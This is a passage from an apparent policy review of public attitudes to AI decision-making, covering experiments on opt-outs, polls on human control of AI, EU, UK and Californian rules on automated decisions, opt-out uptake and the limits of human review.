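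However, participants may have preferred the system with more features marked "available" without thinking about how the features would work together, which would also keep the value of the opt-out constant. An opt-out gives applicants a human evaluator as well as a choice, so people who never wanted AI to assess them would value it even if they didn't care about choice in general.

The opt-out mattered just as much when a human already made the final decision, which suggests that it was more than a way to reach a human. But an applicant might still want to avoid the AI's screening or suggestions, so this doesn't prove that people valued the choice for its own sake. Wang and colleagues also did not state how accurate the human evaluation would be. They note that job seekers can apply elsewhere, and that the results may differ where people can't. In a benefits office, an opt-out might matter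 more because it is the only way to avoid the AI.

In another set of experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Some therefore talked to an AI they had not chosen. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen AI.

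This shows that people who want AI respond to it better, but not that having a choice is the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the conversation partner, not the opportunity to choose, and people who choose AI probably already like it more. Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had asked for a human. Some objections to compulsory AI may therefore fade with use, although a pleasant conversation is very different from having a benefit claim refused.

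A public service experiment could avoid these problems by describing the same AI system to everyone and letting only half of them choose a human official instead, who is just as fast and accurate. This would give that half a choice without reducing expected harm. If people believed the speed and accuracy figures but objected less to the AI when they could refuse it, that would be much better evidence that compulsion matters.

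### Unfairness, distrust and high stakes

Unfairness between groups does not seem to be the main reason people prefer human decision-makers. In the pretrial scenario, Bansak and Paulson varied the rates at which white and minority defendants were wrongly jailed. Closing a 20-point gap between the two rates affected people's choices about as much as lowering both by 3 points. People gave fairness similar weight whether they were judging humans or algorithms. When asked directly, though, 26% named fairness as their top priority.

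Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, also found limits to what people would give up for fairness. Support for algorithms designed to reduce differences in outcomes between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. But people may also call a process unfair because they can't challenge its decisions. That complaint is much harder to separate from lack of control, since a right of appeal makes a process fairer by giving people some control over it.

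People may oppose AI in public services because they see it as another tool of a government they already distrust. In the British welfare study, people's reluctance to let AI decide correlated strongly with how much trust they said the government would lose by using it (0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants). These correlations do not show that distrust causes the reluctance, because participants gave both ratings for the same AI programs, and a program with a high error rate would score badly on both.

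AI can also appeal to people who distrust it, if they trust officials even less. When parking permits depended on an official's discretion, participants in the permit study leaned towards systems that left humans only 25% of the decision, perhaps because they worried about favouritism. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, reports an American experiment in which people from racial minorities had no clear preference between AI and officials from other racial groups. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a recruitment experiment with more than 11,000 Europeans. Those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less concerned about discrimination by AI.

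These results complicate the claim about control. A citizen usually has no more personal control over an official than over a machine, and can rarely choose which official decides their case. If lack of personal control or choice were the main problem, who the official is should matter much less.

High stakes plausibly explain why Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found strong aversion to AI in law and welfare, and why claimants are reluctant to accept it. They explain people's sense of lost control less well. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, the three added problems increased that sense by about 1.5 points for tax returns but only 1.1 for bail, although a bail decision can put someone in jail. Participants may have found it easier to imagine a wrong tax assessment than an arrest, and judges still formally made the bail decisions. Stakes are also part of expected harm, so if people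 object more to AI in court because mistakes there do more damage, that supports the prediction reading.

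## Opinion polls on losing control, human oversight and opting out

Most people in the public service experiments were reacting to systems they had only just read about. National polls show how common the same worries are in the population and whether they are spreading. They are less useful for explaining the worries, because pollsters seldom ask how likely or how bad people think a harm would be.

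### Human control as a job for government

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and has a margin of error of 2.9 points. About 8 in 10 people thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. About as many thought it that important for the government to protect workers. Only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

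People rated each priority separately, so they did not have to choose between human control and jobs. If 80% chose each one, at least 60% must have chosen both.

Other polls that month measured fear more directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they too want to slow development but not stop it.

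Americans agree much less about which humans should be in control. Fox News found that men and older voters preferred that Congress oversee AI, while women and younger voters preferred that the technology industry monitor itself. But in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. People who want human control in principle may therefore find little comfort in the humans who would have it, just as the participants felt threatened by a shopping app that served its developers.

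People who expect more harm from AI are more likely to want more regulation. In a survey of Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it. That compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

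The last figure could mean that some people value control over AI even when they expect little harm from it. But the group is small, and its members may have other reasons. Some may expect AI to do much more good than harm but still want protection against a rare disaster. Others may be optimistic because they think governments will step in.

### A say in whether AI is used

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). In the survey, 13% thought they had much control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% thought they had some, and 57% thought they had little or none.

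The survey also asked people about control over how AI is used in their lives. 61% wanted more control, 17% were comfortable with what they had and 21% were not sure. A year earlier, the figures were 55%, 19% and 26%. The rise in people wanting more control coincided with a larger fall in the share who were unsure than in the share who were comfortable.

Whether AI is used in someone's life mainly concerns involuntary exposure, while how it is used is closer to personal control. The two questions also offered different answer choices, so the results can't show whether involuntary exposure or lack of control bothers people more.

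Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, came closer to asking about an opt-out. They surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Having a say could mean being able to refuse or just being consulted, so the 63% figure does not measure how many would turn AI down.

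Much of this demand comes from people who don't know of any AI use in their own treatment. Only 16% said a provider had used it, while 37% said none had and 46% were not sure. Even if everyone in the 16% wanted more say, another 47% of adults must want it too. They may be concerned about what providers will do in future, or might already be doing without telling them.

People also wanted to know about AI when the stakes were low. These are the shares who thought a provider should tell them about each use:

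| Use of AI | Should tell me |
|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

A wrong diagnosis can kill someone, while a scheduling error usually wastes an afternoon. If people wanted to know only because of the possible harm, one might expect a drop of more than 25 points. The pattern looks a little like the fixed objection *k* on the imposition reading. But respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, so the figures don't distinguish mild curiosity about the scheduling software from willingness to change doctors over it.

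Other evidence on healthcare fits the prediction reading. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% to 42%, and the share who thought AI could make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. People may have become less willing to accept AI because they expected less from it.

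Research from Britain and Switzerland offers rough comparisons. Tennant and colleagues' British survey asked about the public's consent to self-driving vehicles, not about an individual's right to refuse. In Switzerland, researchers let people say that AI should have no part in a decision.

### Human-only decisions in Switzerland

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Participants chose the best way to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table averages their answers across the seven decisions.

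| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% | −1.2 |
| AI decides, a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% | −3.9 |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% | −1.5 |
| A human alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% | +7.5 |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% | −0.9 |

Support for human-only decisions rose by more than two fifths, though two thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI. Very few people had wanted AI to decide alone, and most of the increase was matched by falling support for arrangements in which a human checked the AI or made the decision. Because those arrangements already included human control, many people seem to have become warier of having AI involved at all.

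Fear of runaway AI is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers told participants to think about systems in use today and their obvious further developments, not about machines that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

Resistance to AI varied by decision, which suggests that expected harm matters. In 2023, about 40% of people wanted only humans involved in the decisions with the most serious consequences for a person, such as ending therapy or releasing a prisoner. Resistance was much weaker for setting insurance premiums and detecting fake news. But Baumann and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI or the human would be, so participants may also have assumed that AI is worse at judging a prisoner than at spotting a false story.

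American opinion changed at about the same time. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. These are the results from Pew Research Center:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
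| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. The 2-point rise in the latest year is within the margin of error. AI became far more capable and autonomous after 2023, so if autonomy were driving public concern, the figure might have kept rising. But the question has only three answers, so people who were already more concerned than excited cannot report that they have become more worried.

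Neither trend shows what caused the jump. ChatGPT gave many people their first direct experience of AI, but Baumann and colleagues also found a large increase in Swiss news coverage and parliamentary activity. The change in Switzerland also varied by gender and education. Women became significantly less accepting of AI in five of the seven decisions, while men did so only for the loan decision. People with university degrees changed their views little, while those with less education became more critical.

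### Other worries that compete with control

Most Americans say human control is important, but losing it may not be what worries them most. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents to the German survey by Brauner and colleagues similarly rated criminal misuse worse than AI beyond human control.

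Those Germans still chose human control and supervision as their top priority for governing AI. The two views are compatible, since supervision might also stop criminals from using AI. Many of the 8 in 10 Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control could therefore be mainly afraid of other people misusing it.

The apparent importance of control depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it:

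| Type of question | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a priority | Labow, September 2026 | About 80% call human control extremely or very important |
| Rate a fear | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Choose between two fears | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 33% choose autonomous AI agents |
| Explain a view in one's own words | Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | 17% of those who see high risks mention control |

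The 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words. Their most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships (27%), followed by concerns about accurate information (18%) and about people's ability to control AI (17%), while 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Only about one adult in ten, therefore, both saw high risks and brought up control without prompting (17% of 57%).

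That figure may be out of date, because it comes from more than a year before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the September polls. It also covers more than fears of runaway machines. For example, Kennedy and colleagues quote one man under this heading who worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

Jobs are at least as prominent a worry as control. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked whether they worry more about that or about AI escaping human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of 1,397 adults surveyed in March expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

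Concern about AI has kept rising among people under 30, while most of the increase among older people came before 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that the share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Their growing concern could therefore come more from worry about jobs than from fear of autonomous machines.

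Losing a job to a machine is also an involuntary loss of control over one's life. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is losing jobs, including his own. Theusch also brought up *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A pollster would record his main concern as jobs, but lack of control and expected harm are both part of it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of people said they would not want a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor, which is a worry about control even for those who keep their jobs.

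Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present problems. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses.

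This result is good evidence that the most extreme kind of lost control is not most people's chief worry. It does not show that control matters little, because a catastrophe is much less certain than harms that have already happened. Someone who multiplies probability by severity could reasonably worry more about bias today than about extinction, depending on the odds they assume. The result also has little bearing on involuntary exposure, since a job applicant rejected by a biased system usually did not choose to have AI assess them.

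The uses of AI that Americans accept are better evidence about choice. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefits claims, and 61% in identifying criminal suspects. Neither claimants nor suspects can opt out of such searches. People could usually ignore AI's advice about religion or love, yet 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

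The imposed uses of AI were not less popular than the others, which suggests that involuntariness is not the main objection. People seem to care more about whether the task suits a machine. But most respondents probably did not picture themselves as the claimant or the suspect, and benefit claimants in Dong and colleagues' experiments were more reluctant than other people to let AI decide. In addition, 60% wanted AI to have no part in decisions about governing the country, a role that would affect everyone.

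### Using AI while expecting harm

Concern has not stopped people from using AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question had changed. About a quarter used them every day. The same people were more likely to expect a negative than a positive impact from AI over the next 20 years:

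| Impact of AI on ... | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| them personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

The enthusiasts and the worriers are partly the same people. Even if everyone who expected a positive impact on society used chatbots, at least 33% of adults, or two thirds of all users, would be using them without that expectation.

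The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and compared them by how much they use AI.

| Group | Positive about AI's impact | Negative about AI's impact |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% |

Light users were as negative as people who did not use AI at all, and even heavy users were more often negative than positive.

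One possible explanation is that people like the AI they choose and dislike the AI others impose on them. A chatbot user decides when to open it, what to ask and whether to believe the answer, but can't make those choices about an employer's screening software. Kennedy and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since 73% of people would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, while 61% wanted more control over how it is used in their lives.

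However, expected harm can explain the gap just as well. Most of the benefit of using a chatbot goes to the user, but people who avoid chatbots can still lose their jobs or fall for AI-generated fakes. Suppose someone gains £50 a year from a chatbot but expects AI as a whole to cost them £200 through lower wages and fraud. Giving up the chatbot would lose them the £50 and save none of the £200. They have good reason to keep using it while wishing AI had never been invented, even if they don't mind the lack of choice itself.

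In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults used chatbots. About 61% of those users said chatbots helped their productivity, and about 10% said chatbots hurt it (30% and 5% of all adults). But 71% of all adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, a harm they could not fully avoid by staying away from chatbots.

People may also be more optimistic about themselves than about others. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Workers cannot choose whether AI replaces them or anyone else, so having a choice does not explain that difference. The same optimism could explain why people in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues were less negative about AI's impact on themselves than on society.

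People do not always freely choose to use AI. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work tasks, and some of their employers presumably expect it. Search engines also place AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults read them. People can skip these summaries but did not ask for them.

Younger people's answers also complicate the idea that chosen use and imposed exposure explain the gap. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but adults under 30 are the most likely to expect harm to society (48%, against 37% of those 50 and over). This may be because they resent imposed AI more, but it may also be because they have more of their working lives ahead of them.

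A pollster could test the effect of choice more directly by telling a random half of respondents that patients can refuse a doctor's note-taking software, then asking all respondents how much they object to the software. Yam and colleagues asked about having a say and about note-taking, but not about the two together.

### Leading questions and missing costs

The wording of a question can make agreement almost automatic. The AP-NORC question presents human control as something for the government to ensure, and few people would call that unimportant. The question leaves out what kind of system might escape control and what the government would do about it, so someone who imagines a runaway superintelligence can give the same answer as someone who wants a human to answer the phone at the tax office.

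Most of these questions also leave out the downsides of control. One exception was in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, where 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who want a slowdown wouldn't see it as a downside, and in the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 64% of people thought AI was developing too quickly.

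Costs that people have to pay themselves can have a much larger effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Support for human oversight might also fall if people knew it meant higher taxes or a longer wait for a benefit payment. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, people were willing to accept more wrongful rejections in return for faster decisions.

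One question in the March Quinnipiac University Poll seems to separate oversight from accuracy. It asked people who should read their medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign that people lack trust in AI.

The 81% may only have wanted to reduce mistakes. A human who is less accurate overall can still notice something the AI misses, and the question did not say that a second reading would cost more or take longer. The 14% are more revealing because they rejected the more accurate reader altogether. They may want a human in charge, but they may also have doubted the proof that the AI was more accurate, as passengers seem to have doubted that the self-driving taxi was equally safe.

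Recent news could also have inflated the figures from September. Fortune notes that even leaders of AI companies had been calling for a slowdown, and the September Quinnipiac University Poll followed warnings about rogue agents. But general opinion had been negative for months. The share of respondents who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 63% in February (Gottfried and colleagues), 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 64% in September (AP-NORC). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. The news may have affected answers about human control or survival more, because it covered those subjects.

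American polls are also a poor guide to other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries. People there may expect less harm from AI, trust their governments more to control it, or mind less about having no choice, but a general question about concern can't show which of these reasons apply.

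## Opt-outs and human review in practice

Opting out of AI takes more effort than telling a pollster you want more say over it, and voting can stop a project, so both are better tests of how much people mind having AI imposed on them. But people can refuse AI only where a law or an organisation lets them, and most of the laws grant something weaker than a right to refuse.

### What the law gives a person

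Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a general right of refusal. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as a refusal of credit. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

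The European Commission proposed loosening this rule in 2025. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the proposed change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still has to agree a final text with the European Parliament, and until then the original Article 22 applies.

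Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. But the overseer works for the organisation that uses the system, and Article 14 does not let the person being judged refuse the system or demand a review.

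These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it affects AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

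California comes closer to offering an ordinary opt-out. Under the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that uses software to make a significant decision about someone, such as whether to give them a loan, has to tell them in advance and let them opt out. If they opt out after the processing has begun, the business has 15 business days to stop. It must not retaliate, and it generally has to wait a year before asking them to reconsider. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

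The exceptions are large. A business can withhold the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. Employers and colleges can withhold it without offering an appeal if they use the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job or the course, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The American job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued both an opt-out and a human review, but a Californian employer may not have to offer either. The rules also exclude government agencies, so they would not help a claimant at a benefits office.

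In February 2026, when the remaining parts of its new rules took effect, the UK moved away from letting people refuse automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. The main restriction is that decisions using sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, need the person's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to respond to it, human intervention on request and a way to contest it.

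| Law | Status in December 2026 | Right to refuse | Human reviewer on request | Overseer inside the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| California's regulations | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | Yes, with exceptions | Only if the business offers it instead of refusal | Not required |
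| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Mostly no | Yes | Not required |

All these rules except Article 14 apply only when no human is properly involved. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, points out that human review therefore has two legal roles. It can be something the organisation owes a person after an automated decision, or the reason a decision doesn't count as automated. An organisation that puts a human in the process from the start may owe the person less.

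The new safeguards can, oddly, give fewer rights to people with more to lose, as the two British benefits described earlier show. If an official properly reviews an Employment and Support Allowance claim, the decision is not solely automated, so the safeguards do not apply, though other rights of appeal may. A computer awards Scottish Child Payment without human involvement, so the safeguards presumably do apply, even though the computer makes only decisions that favour the claimant.

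A lot therefore depends on what counts as human involvement. In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The UK requires "meaningful" involvement but lets ministers define what that means in particular cases. Its test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision that an official could have changed but never looked at would not count.

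### How many people opt out

There is no good count of how many people refuse AI under these laws. The best figures come from England's health service, where patients can stop organisations from using their confidential records for research and planning. This opt-out applies to data sharing and doesn't let patients refuse AI in their own treatment. But it resembles an AI opt-out in that a large public system includes everyone who does not object.

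By November 2024, 3,619,104 people had opted out, or 5.40% of registered patients, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*. The share was 5.62% on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a repeated survey of public attitudes.

In the same survey, however, 27% of respondents thought they had opted out, nearly five times the official share. Some may live outside England or have used a different opt-out, such as one held by their family doctor, but many probably believe they have left a system that still includes them. Another 36% did not know they could opt out, and 21% were unsure.

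The official figure has also risen quickly in the past. In 2021 the government planned to collect family doctors' records in a central database. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that more than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million, about 2% of all patients, in June, after a high-profile campaign against the plan. Strongman, who studied the surge's possible effects on health data, also links it to the proposed database. In the 18 months to May 2026, the share of patients opted out rose by only about a tenth as much as in June 2021.

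The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses facial recognition at airport checkpoints and says travellers can decline it. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, said that 74% of the people the group surveyed did not know they could decline, according to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025).

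The Algorithmic Justice League's report, *Comply to Fly*, concludes that many travellers experienced a voluntary scan as mandatory. It draws on 420 scorecards that travellers at 91 airports submitted between March 2024 and June 2025. Of these travellers, 99% got no verbal notice of the opt-out from officers, and half did not report seeing a sign. Of those who opted out, 67% reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what felt like extra scrutiny, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*.

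People who had a bad experience were probably more likely to fill in a scorecard for a campaign group, so these percentages may be too high for travellers in general. The scorecards also can't show what share of all passengers refuse the scan. But a government watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, also found that signs and officers often failed to make clear that the scan was voluntary. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* reports that an officer wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause delays.

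### Indifference, ignorance and effort

A low opt-out rate could mean that few people object. It could also mean that people object but don't know they can leave, or find leaving too much trouble. In a simple model, the rate is the product of three shares:

opt-out rate = share who object × share of objectors who know × share of those who act

The English opt-out rate of 5.62% is consistent with very different levels of objection. The rate would be 6% if 6% of people objected and all of them opted out. It would also be 6% if 40% objected, half of those knew they could opt out, and 30% of those who knew did so.

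The 2021 surge is evidence against pure indifference, since more than a million people opted out in a month after a campaign told them about the opt-out and gave them a reason to use it. But the campaign could have raised all three shares at once, because people who learned about the database for the first time may also have started to object to it. It is also unclear why people opted out. A patient might have feared a leak, which is a forecast of harm, or resented that the government would take the records of anyone who stayed silent.

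In the patient survey, 83% of people who had opted out used the health service's app, compared with 74% of all respondents. Understanding Patient Data takes this as a sign that people who opt out are not disengaged from healthcare. It also fits the idea that the effort and knowledge needed to opt out limit how many people do, because those who are comfortable with the app may find it easier to work out how. A public consultation for the health service, *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice*, calls the existing set of choices complex and potentially confusing.

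Opting out of an airport scan involves the discomfort of arguing with an officer while other passengers wait, so a traveller might dislike the scan quite strongly and still submit to it. In other cases, opting out can make an objection look stronger than it is. Someone who opts out of data sharing gives up very little personally, because the benefits of research go to everyone, so even a mild objection might be enough.

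### Whether an exit lowers concern

People may value being able to opt out even if they never do. In the forecasting experiments, many more people accepted a model when they could adjust it slightly. If AI opt-outs reassure people in the same way, low uptake would be a sign of success.

So far, there is little evidence that opt-outs reassure people. English patients had been able to opt out since 2018, but that did not prevent the revolt against the database in 2021, when campaigners asked people to opt out. An opt-out can't reassure people who don't know it exists, and it may not reassure travellers who expect trouble for using it.

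An opt-out also has to cover what people are worried about. In the patient survey, 54% of respondents had heard of plans for doctors and nurses to use AI tools, but only 35% supported them. That was the largest gap between awareness and support for any plan listed. The data opt-out doesn't help a patient who dislikes those tools, because it covers only uses of data beyond their own care.

Offering a choice could even increase concern, since Nordgren and colleagues found that chosen risks can seem worse. Someone who could have refused an AI's decision and didn't might expect to blame themselves if it went wrong. Californian businesses will use the same notice to tell customers about the software, perhaps for the first time, and about their right to refuse it, so a survey before and after the notice would mix the two effects. A cleaner study, run before the rules require businesses to tell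 everyone, would compare customers told only about the software with customers also told that they can refuse it.

### Votes against data centres

Households can't individually opt out of a nearby data centre, but their town can sometimes vote to block it. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, in 10 states by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

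These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because a town that turns down a data centre may give up tax revenue and construction jobs. But the 41 places were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody has already organised around the issue, and towns that were happy with their data centres had no reason to vote on them.

It is also doubtful that voters were reacting to AI. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. People could raise the same objections to a steelworks or a chemical plant, and all of them concern expected harm. The Politico poll mentioned earlier suggests the same, since even a small rise in energy bills cut support for a local data centre.

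Voting down a local data centre doesn't let residents opt out of AI. The computers can be anywhere, so an AI can still screen their job applications or decide their loans. Moving the building to the next county wouldn't protect them from a runaway AI either. Some residents might still vote against it to slow the industry down or register a protest, and a secret ballot doesn't record voters' reasons.

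The votes do fit the imposition reading in another way. Neighbours of a data centre bear the noise and the higher bills while most of the benefits go elsewhere, much as Slovic and colleagues said of people living near a reactor. They may object to a company making that decision for them, however small the burden. Developers could test this by promising to cover any increase in bills, use recycled water and run no generators on site. If towns that believed the promise still voted no, bills, water and pollution could not fully explain the opposition. Comparing the result with a vote on an equally large warehouse would then show how much of the remaining opposition was about AI.

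### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Most of the laws rely more on human review than on letting people opt out. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government. This safeguard assumes the human can tell when the machine is wrong.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who signed off.

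The evidence for the first flaw includes findings that reviewers often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong (automation bias) and also overrule it when it is right. Green cites research on judges who departed from risk scores in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. Letting people override an algorithm can therefore bring back the human prejudice it was supposed to reduce.

Some failures come from ordinary working conditions. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comment, made about decisions to ban Gmail accounts, that reviewers have many cases and little time. A person who has half a minute per case and knows that the software is usually right will tend to agree with it.

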